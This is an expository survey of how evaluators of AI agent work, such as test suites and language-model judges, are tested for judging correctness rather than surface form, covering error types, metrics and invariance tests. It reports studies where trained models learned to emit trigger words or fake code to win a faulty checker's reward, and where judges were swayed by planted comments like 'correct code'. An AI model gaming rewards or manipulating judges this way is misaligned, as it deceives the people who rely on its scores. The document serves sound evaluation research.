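# Perturbation suites and real agent attempts as tests of whether an evaluator judges correctness or surface form

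## Evaluators, reference solutions and the two ways a verdict can be wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task using tools, for example by opening files, running code or querying a database. It produces an artifact, such as a patch to a software project, a financial workbook, a proof or changed records in a booking system. An evaluator is anything that returns a verdict or a score on that artifact. Developers use these verdicts to rank agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and to decide whether to reward a model during training.

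SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, contains 500 problems from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch passes only if every test passes, including regression tests, which check that nothing else broke.

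In *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), agents build complete financial models in Excel. A language model then receives the agent's workbook, a reference workbook and a rubric listing the criteria the work must meet. It marks each criterion pass or fail and explains where the work fell short.

Both arrangements rely on a reference solution, a single solution known to be correct that comes with the task. Programmers call it the gold patch. In MBABench, the evaluator uses the reference solution directly. In SWE-bench, no test compares the agent's patch with the gold patch, but the tests come from the same contribution to the project and can depend on details of the gold patch. This matters because a sizeable task usually has many correct solutions.

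### Programs, language models and experts

A verifier is an evaluator that is an executable program, such as a test suite or a check on the final state of a database. It needs few resources to run and nearly always gives the same verdict when rerun. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a tool for generating such programs, reports that verdicts changed between repeated runs on only two of 140 software tasks.

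A verifier's weakness is that it checks only what someone managed to write as code. In one MBABench attempt, an agent summed the wrong four quarters of earnings but got the expected figure because the quarterly values were so close. A program that compared final values would have passed the workbook. Other criteria are not suited to code at all. Whether a formula should lock a cell reference, for example, depends on whether anyone is likely to copy the formula elsewhere, so a fixed rule would flag many harmless cases.

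A judge is an evaluator that is a language model, with or without tools. Judges can apply criteria in plain language, and they cost far less than people, which is the main reason Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, give for their spread. They differ a good deal in what they get to see. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared several on investment-banking tasks. One judge read only the log of the agent's actions. Another read text that software had extracted from the changed files, and a third, named Gandalf, opened the files itself and ran its own checks. (Dücker and colleagues call all of these "verifiers". Below, the word always means a program.)

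Human experts supply the verdicts against which researchers measure the other two, but expert grading is slow and expensive. Two MBAs and three finance professionals spent more than 700 hours on MBABench's rubric, test cases and annotations. Experts also disagree with each other. In the Dücker study, two practising bankers independently graded 2,464 criteria and gave the same verdict on 92.1% of them. A senior reviewer then settled the rest and corrected some of the verdicts they had agreed on. This disagreement is a reason for some caution when judges measured against such labels differ by a point or two.

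### Over-rejection and over-acceptance

An evaluator can give a wrong pass-or-fail verdict by failing correct work (over-rejection) or passing incorrect work (over-acceptance).

One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a diagram tool that reads Python's type hints. The gold patch happened to introduce a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name even though the task description never mentions it. An agent that fixes the problem using a different function name fails with an import error before any test checks what its code does.

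The plainest case of over-acceptance comes from a set of airline customer-service tasks in *Veritas*. On 24 of them, the reference solution leaves the database unchanged because the right response involves no booking or cancellation. The verifier does not score the agent's expected actions on these tasks either, so it cannot distinguish a correct run from an agent that did nothing.

Neither error is rare. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. That rate does not carry over to the whole benchmark, but the flawed problems alone make up about 16% of its 500. OpenAI then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, roughly 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are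 broken. Some tests enforce details that the prompt never specified, so they can reject correct solutions, while others check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

### Counting the errors

Every graded submission falls into one of four cells.

| | Correct work | Wrong work |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator passes it | *a*: correct acceptance | *b*: over-acceptance |
| Evaluator fails it | *c*: over-rejection | *d*: correct rejection |

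Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, (*a* + *d*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of correct work that the evaluator accepts, *a* / (*a* + *c*), and the share of wrong work that it rejects, *d* / (*b* + *d*). F1 measures how well the evaluator identifies whichever class is chosen as "positive". It is 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*) if that class is correct work and 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*) if it is wrong work.

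In a hypothetical set of 100 submissions, 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. One evaluator accepts everything. Another makes mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of work, accepting 64 of the 80 correct submissions and rejecting 16 of the 20 wrong ones.

| | Accepts everything | Right on 80% of each class |
|---|---|---|
| Cells *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | 80, 20, 0, 0 | 64, 4, 16, 16 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
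| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 80% |
| F1, correct work positive | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| F1, wrong work positive | 0 | 0.62 |

The first evaluator could reach its verdicts without reading the submissions, yet it has the same accuracy as the second. Its F1 score, with correct work as the positive class, is higher than the second's because the F1 formula leaves out correct rejections. Accuracy also depends on the share of submissions that are correct. If 20 were correct and 80 wrong, accepting everything would give 20% accuracy, while balanced accuracy would stay at 50%.

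Real datasets are often lopsided in this way. The bankers marked 66.3% of criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without finding any faults. Dücker and colleagues therefore report F1 on the unmet criteria, which is zero for that judge. But F1 also depends on the share of criteria that are unmet. A judge that always answered "unmet" would score 0.504 on the banking tasks and 0.747 on a second set of tasks, where most criteria were unmet.

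Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for balanced accuracy because the purpose of benchmarks is to compare models. Their argument uses Youden's J, the share of correct work accepted minus the share of wrong work accepted. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) / 2, so the two measures always rank evaluators the same way. Suppose 60% of one agent's work is correct and 40% of another's. The second evaluator in the table accepts 80% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, so the agents' measured pass rates are 56% and 44%. The measured gap of 12 points is the true gap of 20 multiplied by J, which is 0.6 for this evaluator. For the evaluator that accepts everything, J is zero and so is the measured gap. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, report J multiplied by 100, so a constant verdict scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 100.

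The derivation assumes that the evaluator errs at the same rates on both agents' work. If the evaluator wrongly rejects one agent's style of solution more often than the other's, it can reverse the ranking as well as shrink the gap.

Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which type of error dominates. When Dücker and colleagues changed the model behind Gandalf from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1-Sol, there was no statistically clear difference in F1. Yet over the 2,464 criteria, over-acceptances fell by about 92 and over-rejections rose by 155. The GPT-6.1-Sol version is far stricter, even though the two would look interchangeable on a leaderboard of judges.

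Papers differ on which class they call "positive", so "false positive" can refer to opposite errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses the term for wrong work that earns a reward. Yin and colleagues also count correct work as positive. Dücker and colleagues count unmet criteria as positive, so their false positive is correct work that the judge failed. Every result below is therefore described as over-rejection or over-acceptance, whatever the original paper called it.

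### What each error costs

On a benchmark, over-acceptance inflates scores, while over-rejection hides ability and can also favour models that have already seen the reference solution, because the tests reject valid alternatives to it. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests check for an `edit_only` parameter that the task description does not explicitly require, and the model's reasoning shows it recalling the parameter from the software's release notes.

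In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the evaluator's verdict is the reward. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a verifier or judge gives each one a 1 or a 0, and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to above-average rewards among those attempts. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

Over-rejection harms training by producing those empty groups. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) collected 226,000 mathematics answers that a popular rule-based verifier had rejected. Two language models, checking independently, agreed that 38.5% of the rejected answers were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. Early in training, the verifier found no correct attempt on about half of the problems, compared with 35% when the language models judged the attempts. The verifier's errors removed the learning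 signal from the problems that make up the difference.

Over-acceptance can harm training more than over-rejection. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained small models on sums of decimal numbers and planted specific faults in the checker. When the checker rejected correct answers containing a common formatting mark, the models dropped the mark and eventually did about as well as with a clean checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", training stalled below the level reached with a clean checker. When it accepted any answer containing "python", the models learned to write imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and accuracy fell to almost nothing. A low initial rate of over-acceptance did not prevent these failures, because the models learned to produce the trigger word.

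Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out mathematically when reward rises while correctness falls. They also show that the data available during training are in general not enough to detect the errors a verifier accepts, so somebody has to audit the work separately.

Over-rejection can lower a model's final score as well as slow its training. Gupta and Joshi, summarising the TinyV training runs, report final scores of 51.82 with the faulty verifier and 54.46 after its repair. Nearly all of this evidence, though, comes from mathematics and short programs. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies for long, many-step agent tasks, and Dücker and colleagues did not measure the effect of either error. It is a reasonable guess that the same pattern holds for workbooks and software projects.

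### What a high agreement rate leaves open

The MBABench judge reached an accuracy of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 0.88 against 408 expert annotations. These are good figures, but they measure how often the judge was right on that collection of work, not which features of the work determined its verdicts. If the correct workbooks in a collection also tend to be the tidy ones, or the ones that most resemble the reference solution, a judge that responds only to tidiness or resemblance will agree with the experts much of the time.

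Something like this happens in the data researchers use to check judges. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, took five public sets of labelled comparisons and built predictors that used only surface form. These predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, while guessing between two options would get about half. Surface form cannot by itself account for agreement above 90%, but it may account for part of an agreement rate, and the rate alone doesn't show how much.

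To find out whether an evaluator judges correctness or surface form, a tester needs solutions that look right but are wrong, or look wrong but are right. Edited solutions can provide such cases, as can real attempts by agents that solved the task in their own way.

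## What separates correctness from surface form

A tester who wants such cases must first decide which differences between two solutions matter. Consider a task that requires a Python function to remove duplicates from a list and keep the remaining elements in their original order. The reference solution goes through the list and copies every element that it has not copied already:

```python
def remove_duplicates(xs):
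    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

An agent might replace the whole body with `return list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, which makes each element a key in a dictionary, Python's lookup table. A dictionary holds each key only once and keeps keys in the order they were added, so the function returns the same list as the reference and is a valid alternative.

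Another agent might write `return list(set(xs))`. A set also discards duplicates, but it has no fixed order. In an example from a University of Vermont programming textbook, this expression turns `[1, 1, 2, 2, 5, 3, 3, 4]` into `[1, 2, 3, 4, 5]`, while the reference would return `[1, 2, 5, 3, 4]`.

The two replacements look almost the same, and neither looks like the loop, so grouping the three programs by appearance would put the valid alternative with the wrong program. Comparing outputs can also mislead. All three return `[1, 2, 3]` on `[1, 1, 2, 3]`, because a set of small whole numbers usually comes out in ascending order. The set version would pass a test suite that contained only sorted lists like this one.

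Whether two solutions differ in correctness or only in surface form depends on the correct verdict for each. Let *V*(*x*, *c*) be the correct verdict on a solution *x* under a criterion *c*. Two solutions *x* and *x′* are equivalent under that criterion if *V*(*x*, *c*) = *V*(*x′*, *c*). Under the criterion "removes duplicates and keeps the original order", the loop and the dictionary version are equivalent, and the set version is equivalent to neither. An evaluator judges correctness if it gives two solutions the same verdict exactly when they are equivalent. A change to a solution is a change of surface form under a criterion if it does not change the correct verdict.

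Chen and colleagues classify an edit by its effect on the correct verdict. The size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate that effect. Changing "some" to "all" can make a scientific claim go beyond its evidence, while rewriting a whole paragraph may change nothing that the criterion covers.

The relation distinguishes only between answers that receive different verdicts. With a single pass-or-fail criterion, the set version is equivalent to a function that always returns an empty list, since both fail. A rubric with more criteria would distinguish them.

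### Invariance and discrimination

Under the definition, an evaluator needs both invariance and discrimination. Invariance means giving equivalent solutions the same verdict. An evaluator lacks invariance if it passes the loop but fails the dictionary version, or if it accepts only the reference. Discrimination means giving different verdicts to solutions that are not equivalent. An evaluator lacks discrimination if it passes both the loop and the set version.

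Chen and colleagues measure each demand by comparing an evaluator's verdicts on an item and an edited copy of it. Invariance is the share of pairs in which the evaluator's verdict stays the same when the edit preserves the correct verdict. Discrimination, which they call construct sensitivity, is the share in which the evaluator's verdict changes when the edit changes the correct verdict. A tester needs both numbers, as a few artificial evaluators show.

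| Evaluator | Invariance | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reverses its verdict after any edit | 0 | 1 |
| Always gives the correct verdict | 1 | 1 |
| Always gives the wrong verdict | 1 | 1 |

The evaluator that passes everything is perfectly invariant but useless. Averaging invariance and discrimination doesn't help much, because the top three rows all average 0.5. Chen and colleagues also prove that neither number limits the other, since an evaluator could keep its verdict with any probability on one kind of pair and change it with any probability on the other. They therefore never report discrimination without invariance, and they treat discrimination as uninterpretable if invariance falls below a minimum set in advance.

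The bottom row shows a small gap in the definition. An evaluator that is always wrong still separates correct solutions from incorrect ones, but it swaps the labels. Checking its verdict on one solution whose correctness is known, such as the reference, is enough to rule this out.

Real judges can come close to the top row. Chen and colleagues asked seven of them whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Moving the pass mark of a judge that gives scores can make it better at ignoring harmless edits but worse at catching harmful ones, or the reverse, so the researchers set each judge's pass mark to keep invariance at 0.90 or more. On average, the judges then kept their verdict after 94.5% of edits to formatting, register or clause order, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that made a claim overreach, such as turning "may reduce noise" into "reduces noise". Llama 4 Scout tied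 for the highest invariance, keeping its verdict on 97.9% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 9.3% of the harmful ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most discriminating judge, changed its verdict on 56.1% of the harmful edits.

All seven models are small or inexpensive, and they read single sentences. The gap may be much larger or smaller for a frontier model that opens a workbook and runs checks. But a tester who measured only invariance would have ranked Llama 4 Scout above Claude Haiku 4.5, and the same mistake is possible with any judge.

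### The same programs under different requirements

The dictionary version can't always replace the loop. Dictionary keys must be hashable, which means Python can compute a fixed number from each key and use it to find the key quickly. Numbers and strings are hashable, but lists are not. Given `[[1], [1], [2]]`, the loop returns `[[1], [2]]`, while the dictionary version stops with an error. This is easy to overlook. On Python's issue tracker, Dominik V. (2020) proposed adding a warning about hashability to the official advice on removing duplicates.

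The programs also differ in speed. The loop compares each new element with those it has already kept, so a list of *n* different elements takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 elements. A dictionary needs roughly one lookup per element. *Remove Duplicates From a List* gives timings of 634 milliseconds for a loop and 11 milliseconds for the set version, which uses the same kind of lookup as a dictionary.

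Whether speed affects correctness depends on the task. Nobody would notice a slow run in most office scripts, but speed can decide the verdict in a programming contest. The 83 contest problems collected in *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues, 2026) have time and memory limits, and a program that runs too long fails even if its method would eventually give the right answer.

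Whether order matters also depends on the task. The description of a duplicate-removal recipe on ActiveState, a code-sharing site, specifies only "some permutation" of the distinct elements. The version that uses a set is correct for that task, at least when the elements are hashable.

| What the task requires | Loop | Dictionary version | Set version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order; numbers or strings | correct | correct | wrong |
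| Any order; numbers or strings | correct | correct | correct |
| Original order; elements may be lists | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Original order; a million different numbers within one second | wrong | correct | wrong |

The code is the same in every row, but the groups of equivalent programs change. In the last row the loop itself fails because it would need about 500 billion comparisons, which would take more than an hour even at 100 million a second. A task author who added that limit would need a new reference solution.

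Whether code is correct can also depend on the Python version. Before version 3.7, the language did not guarantee that dictionaries keep insertion order. mathspp's *Unique elements from a list* recommends the dictionary-based solution to people running Python 3.8 or later.

Whether the loop and the dictionary version are equivalent depends on the inputs, requirements and environment that the task specifies. A tester who replaces the loop with the dictionary version and labels the result "correct" is assuming that the lists contain only hashable elements. If the task description allows nested lists, the label is wrong, and an evaluator that rightly rejects the edited program will appear to be mistaken.

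The same dependence appears when the criterion is a written policy. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) kept the log of an agent's actions fixed and changed the safety policy that a judge used to label those actions safe or unsafe. Some changes only reworded the policy, such as by moving its exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning stayed the same. Others replaced a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. A judge that ignored the policy would handle the rewordings perfectly but fail to respond to the lenient policy.

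The verdicts of the four judges in the main experiment depended on the policy. Switching it from strict to lenient changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. But rewording the policy also changed verdicts, by up to 9.1 percentage points more than running the judge again did. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, rewording changed no more verdicts than rerunning did.

### When form is itself a requirement

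For some work, the layout and inner structure of a solution are part of its substance, because the user needs them as well as the result. For example, managers and clients who receive a financial workbook from an analyst check the calculations and try out other assumptions.

In a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows from MBABench, the spreadsheet benchmark by Yen and colleagues, an agent calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them into the workbook. The numbers were correct, but a reviewer could not trace how the agent had reached them, and changing an input would not have updated them. The rubric lists hardcoded values separately from the accuracy of the final calculations, so a workbook with the right numbers pasted in meets the accuracy criterion but fails the one on hardcoding.

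The problem is milder when the formulas are present but unreadable. Yen and colleagues compare a single long formula for a company's total expenses with a calculation in labelled steps. Both give the same total, but only the stepwise version meets the criterion for readable logic and lets a busy manager see what each item contributes.

Whether a change is only a surface change therefore depends on the criterion. Replacing a workbook's formulas with their values is a surface change if the criterion concerns the numbers, but it breaks correctness if the criterion concerns how the workbook produces them. Similarly, Chen and colleagues point out that rewriting a sentence in a more formal register is harmless if the criterion is whether the claim fits its evidence, but may change the correct verdict if the criterion is tone.

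A criterion's name doesn't settle whether it tests correctness or surface form, either. In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) put the successor benchmark's ban on pasted numbers in the accuracy criterion, because nobody can verify whether the workbook calculated a pasted answer or the agent copied it from another program. An edit that MBABench's list would count only against the formulas now also makes the answer inaccurate.

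Their accuracy criterion also comes with a list of differences to ignore. An answer may use a minus sign where the reference has parentheses, or a fraction where it has a percentage, and costs may even have the wrong sign. However, an amount in thousands always fails if the reference is in millions. Other criteria in the same rubric require parentheses around negative numbers and a consistent sign convention, so an evaluator has to ignore a minus sign when marking accuracy but penalize it when marking formatting.

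This makes a single overall verdict hard to interpret. Suppose an evaluator fails an untidy workbook with correct calculations. It may be right if it marked the layout criteria as violated, but if it marked accuracy as violated because the workbook looked untidy, it made the error the tester is looking for. The overall verdict is the same in both cases, so the tester needs a verdict on each criterion.

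It also limits which edits a tester can call harmless. The rubric by Poeltl and colleagues has 129 criteria, including font colours, column widths, the zoom level and the cell in which the cursor rests, so almost any visible change to a workbook matters to at least one of them. A tester can still make changes that are irrelevant to one chosen criterion, but must then check only the verdict on that criterion.

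### Tasks that leave the boundary open

The definition assumes that there is a correct verdict, but competent people disagree about the verdict for some tasks and criteria. Chen and colleagues found such disagreement over edits they had expected to be harmless. One type of edit added a clause that restated something already in the sentence, such as changing "aerosols" to "aerosols, the artificially designed particles". Three annotators compared each edited sentence with the original. Pairs of annotators agreed only 40.4% of the time on these edits, compared with 100% for formatting changes.

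The edits caused part of the disagreement. The model that wrote them tended to pad sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which add claims that the evidence does not support. The researchers filtered out these phrases and produced a new batch of 46 lengthened sentences, but the disagreement remained. One annotator thought the claim had changed in 32 of them, while the other two almost never thought so. That annotator agreed well with the others elsewhere, so carelessness does not explain the difference. The instructions did not specify whether describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it.

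The researchers also wrongly included adding a hedge such as "may" in their original list of harmless edits. They removed it once they saw that a hedge weakens the claim.

In finance, the published standards deliberately leave such questions open. The *Financial Modelling Code* from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls for consistent formulas and a clear sign convention. A modeller can show costs as either negative or positive numbers, as long as the choice is the same throughout. ICAEW's *Improve your financial modelling practice* describes the recommendations as high-level, leaving a model's look and feel to the builder's judgement. The code took this form because ICAEW was trying to find common ground among seven existing methodologies, and some methodologies can be "overly prescriptive or organisation-specific", according to ICAEW's *Getting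 your financial models right*.

The definition can still apply when a convention is left open. If either sign convention is acceptable, the two workbooks are equivalent, and an evaluator that accepts only negative costs is wrong. The definition is hard to apply when nobody has decided whether an unusual choice is acceptable.

One response is to set the conventions in advance, as firms already do with internal guidelines. Poeltl and colleagues copied this practice by giving every agent in their benchmark a short document of house standards. It requires negative numbers for costs and outflows, dashes for zeros and a 365-day year for discounting part-periods, among much else. Agents can't lose marks for a convention they had no way to infer. The judge checks the workbook against a known specification, so it doesn't have to work out whether an alternative is acceptable.

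A house standard is a good solution for conventions, where making a choice matters more than which choice is made, but it is incomplete. The standard relies on "ordinary professional practice" and allows departures if the agent notes a reason on the cover, so somebody still has to decide what ordinary practice is and whether a reason is good enough. A house standard also can't settle whether the structure of the workbook is the best fit for its purpose. The rubric counts that criterion as violated only if a clearly better structure exists and the evaluator can describe it, which is sensible but still requires judgement.

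Fixing the conventions also changes the task and makes the evaluator's job easier. A workbook that follows another firm's style would lose marks here, although it might serve its users equally well. A judge that does well when given house standards has not shown that it can recognise a sound alternative without them, a harder skill that many real tasks require.

When testers can't determine the correct answer in advance, they can separate disputed cases from clear ones. Chen and colleagues set a minimum agreement of 75% before collecting any labels and dropped the two types of edit that fell below it. Weng and colleagues kept the disputed cases but counted them separately. Their main dataset has a strict and a lenient human label for each log of an agent's actions. They treated a log as ambiguous if its two labels differed, which happened for about 10% of the data.

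When a judge's verdict on an ambiguous log changes, the change may reflect real uncertainty. That uncertainty can't explain a changed verdict when the log is clear and the reworded policy means the same thing. These cases made up 18% to 43% of all changed verdicts from the four smaller judges and 31% of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. Rewording changed GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts no more often than a plain rerun did, so its errors on clear cases may be random variation rather than a response to the wording.

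## Changes that leave a correct solution correct

The easiest way to make an edited case is to start from a solution whose correct verdict the tester already knows. The tester changes something irrelevant to the criterion, such as the variable names in a program, and confirms that the edited copy still deserves the same verdict. The evaluator then grades the original and the copy in separate sessions with the same instructions. If the two verdicts differ, one is wrong, and the tester knows which. This procedure, called an invariance test, also works on wrong solutions, because renaming variables doesn't remove a bug. If the evaluator fails the original but passes the renamed copy, it has wrongly accepted the copy.

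The idea is older than language models. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) describes a way to test programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest path between two points in a large network. If every link runs both ways, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. A tester can therefore swap the endpoints and run the program again. If the two distances differ, the program has an error. Similarly, swapping two rows in a system of linear equations should not change its solution.

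When the program under test is a judge, its input is a solution and its output is a verdict. The tester can detect a changed verdict without knowing the right answer, as in the shortest-path example.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought this style of testing to language models with a method and tool called CheckList. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) summarises its invariance test: the tester makes an edit that preserves the label, and the model's prediction should stay the same. For example, changing the restaurant's name in a review should not change whether a model classifies the review as positive or negative. CheckList also has a directional test, in which the label should change in a particular way. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, practitioners with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it.

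### From layout to a different algorithm

The deeper an edit goes, the harder it is to confirm that the correct verdict has stayed the same.

| Edit | Ways to secure equivalence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | By construction, with a script that changes only spacing | Indentation has meaning in Python, and spaces inside quoted text are part of the output |
| Renaming and comments | By construction, then compiling or running the code | Code elsewhere still uses the old name |
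| Paraphrase, longer or shorter text | Human review | The new text adds a claim or drops a required fact |
| Reordering | Execution, or a proof that neither step depends on the other | A step runs before the one that supplies its input |
| Condensing an agent's log | Comparison with the recorded actions, human review | The summary omits the action that decides the verdict |
| Different algorithm | Execution on many inputs, or a proof | The two programs differ on an input nobody tried, or one is too slow |

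The duplicate-removal loop can illustrate a shallow edit and a deep one. The shallow edit replaces each variable name with random letters:

```python
def remove_duplicates(zqLmTe):
    hWxPaa = []
    for rUvKod in zqLmTe:
        if rUvKod not in hWxPaa:
            hWxPaa.append(rUvKod)
    return hWxPaa
```

A script can do this by a fixed rule, which almost guarantees equivalence. The exception is the input name in the brackets of the function's first line. Python allows a caller to write `remove_duplicates(xs=[1, 1, 2])`, and that call now fails because the function no longer has an input called `xs`. The tester should either leave such names alone or check how other code calls the function.

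The deep edit keeps a set of the elements already seen, which makes each lookup fast, and uses the list only for the output:

```python
def remove_duplicates(xs):
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

A tester can run this version and the original loop on thousands of random lists and compare the results. If the lists contain only numbers, the results will always match, even though the new version stops with an error on nested lists.

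This version also shows why reordering is risky. The last two lines inside the loop can be swapped, since neither uses the other's result. But if `seen.add(x)` moves above the `if`, every element is already in the set when the program checks for it, so the function always returns an empty list.

After deep edits to code, researchers usually run the program to check that it is still correct. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, had a language model rewrite correct programs, for example in a functional style or with structures from the standard library. They kept a rewritten program only if it passed the task's unit tests, so a faulty rewrite that the tests missed would still be labeled correct.

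Another 19 of their 45 rules preserve what a program does but make it harder to read or maintain, for example by giving variables single-letter names or nesting conditions more deeply. On their scale from 0 to 5, a program with such a flaw can score at most 4 or 3. Such an edit should therefore lower the score from a judge of overall quality but not from a judge of functional correctness.

A proof of equivalence covers every input, including those that nobody thought to run. No procedure can decide equivalence for all pairs of programs, so proofs suit short programs and restricted kinds of rewriting. Using a language model to certify the edits instead may introduce the same weakness that the test is meant to find. *SCRBench* (2026), a benchmark on reasoning about code changes, describes earlier work in which models often failed to recognise that programs were still equivalent after routine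 compiler rewrites, such as calculating a constant in advance.

Human reviewers are usually needed to check that reworded prose keeps its meaning. For their reworded safety policies, Weng and colleagues required three annotators to agree that each rewrite preserved six aspects of meaning, including its scope, its exceptions and who bears the burden of proof. About 97% of the rewrites passed at the first attempt, and the researchers replaced the rest. This standard is strict, but applying it to a full financial workbook or a long agent log would take far more effort than applying it to a short policy.

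### Editing the work, the instructions or the task

An invariance test of how a judge treats surface form has to edit the finished solution. Weng and colleagues instead edited the judge's instructions, as did Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) in *Bias in the Loop*. Zhao and colleagues gave judges the same two pieces of code each time and added cues to the prompt, such as a distraction or an appeal to authority. On a task about unit tests, the distraction lowered a GPT-based judge's accuracy from 77.46% to 62.51%. That is a serious weakness, but it doesn't show whether the judge would treat two equivalent programs alike.

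Other experiments edit the task before the agent starts work. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) removes, adds or falsifies information in the user's request, the written procedures, the earlier context or the tool descriptions. Across ten models, scores fell by an average of 21.8% on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) compares models' success at fixing the same bug in original and rewritten code, using ten prompts for each version. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) reports that coding agents are sensitive to the structure of the code around their task. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) rewords the questions in standard benchmarks.

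All four test the agent or model that does the work. After such an edit the agent produces a new solution, which may deserve a different verdict, so a lower score is not evidence that the judge erred. If the judge did err, that would be hard to detect, because the solution and the verdict have both changed.

### Counting flips

A judge may change its verdict even when it grades exactly the same solution again. The flip rate on edited pairs therefore overstates the effect of the edit, and the tester has to subtract the flip rate on identical repeats. Weng and colleagues call the difference the excess flip rate:

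excess flip rate = flip rate after the edit − flip rate on identical repeats

Suppose a judge grades 200 programs, of which 100 are correct. It grades the original version of each program twice and an edited version once.

| | Same program again | Edited copy |
|---|---|---|
| Pass became fail | 6 | 4 |
| Fail became pass | 6 | 24 |
| Same verdict | 188 | 172 |
| Flip rate | 6% | 14% |

The excess flip rate is 8 percentage points, but the tester learns much more by splitting the flips by direction. Changes from pass to fail fell from 3% to 2%, while changes from fail to pass rose from 3% to 12%, so the edit made the judge more lenient.

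Accuracy may not reflect this at all. Suppose the judge first passed 80 of the 100 correct programs and 30 of the 100 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 75%. If half of the flips in each direction fall on correct programs, it passes 90 correct programs and 40 wrong ones after the edit. Its accuracy is still 75%, because the 10 additional correct programs it passes offset the 10 additional wrong ones.

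Pairing also makes the measurement more precise. In this example, the pass rate rises from 55% to 65%. With pairs, the standard error of that rise, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is about 2.5 percentage points. It would be about 4.9 points if the tester had graded 200 original programs and edited versions of 200 different programs, because one set might contain more programs that pass easily. The rise would then be barely distinguishable from chance.

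The noise baseline can change which judge looks better. In Weng and colleagues' experiment, adding the baseline back to the excess gives these approximate flip rates for reworded policies:

| Judge | Identical repeats | Reworded policy | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 7.9% | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 4.3% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 8.5% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 8.7% | 7.6 |

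Going by the middle column, Claude Haiku 4.5 is the most stable judge, and the other three are about equally unstable. After subtraction, GPT-5.4-mini is the least affected by the rewording, and its excess is too small to distinguish from zero. Gemini 3 Flash is the most affected, and it also returned an unreadable verdict in 153 of 735 reworded cases. Counting those as flips would raise its excess to 26.6%, so testers need to decide how to treat such failures before comparing judges.

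A low excess doesn't make a judge reliable. A judge that decides by coin toss changes its verdict half the time on repeats and half the time after an edit, so its excess is zero. The results should therefore include the baseline too. The baseline has to come from the same set-up as the edited verdicts, since Wang and colleagues found that judges with complex agent workflows scored individual programs less consistently than simpler judges did. Both rates also have to use the same kind of comparison. If a tester compares the edited verdict with a majority vote over several runs but measures noise between single runs, subtracting the baseline removes too much.

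### Equivalent code in five languages

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, ran a large invariance test on code judges. For each of C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go, they took 200 problems from a programming contest for beginners, each with one correct and one wrong human-written solution. They removed all existing comments, then had six language models judge the programs from the task description and the code, without tests or a reference solution.

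Four of the six edits inserted comments. One said "correct code", one claimed an expert had written the program, one attributed it to a beginner, and one described the task wrongly. Of the other two edits, one replaced variable names with random 24-letter strings and the other added a working function that the program never calls. Moon and colleagues compiled all the edited programs. Three of the researchers also inspected the misleading comments, because a language model had inserted those and could have altered the code by accident.

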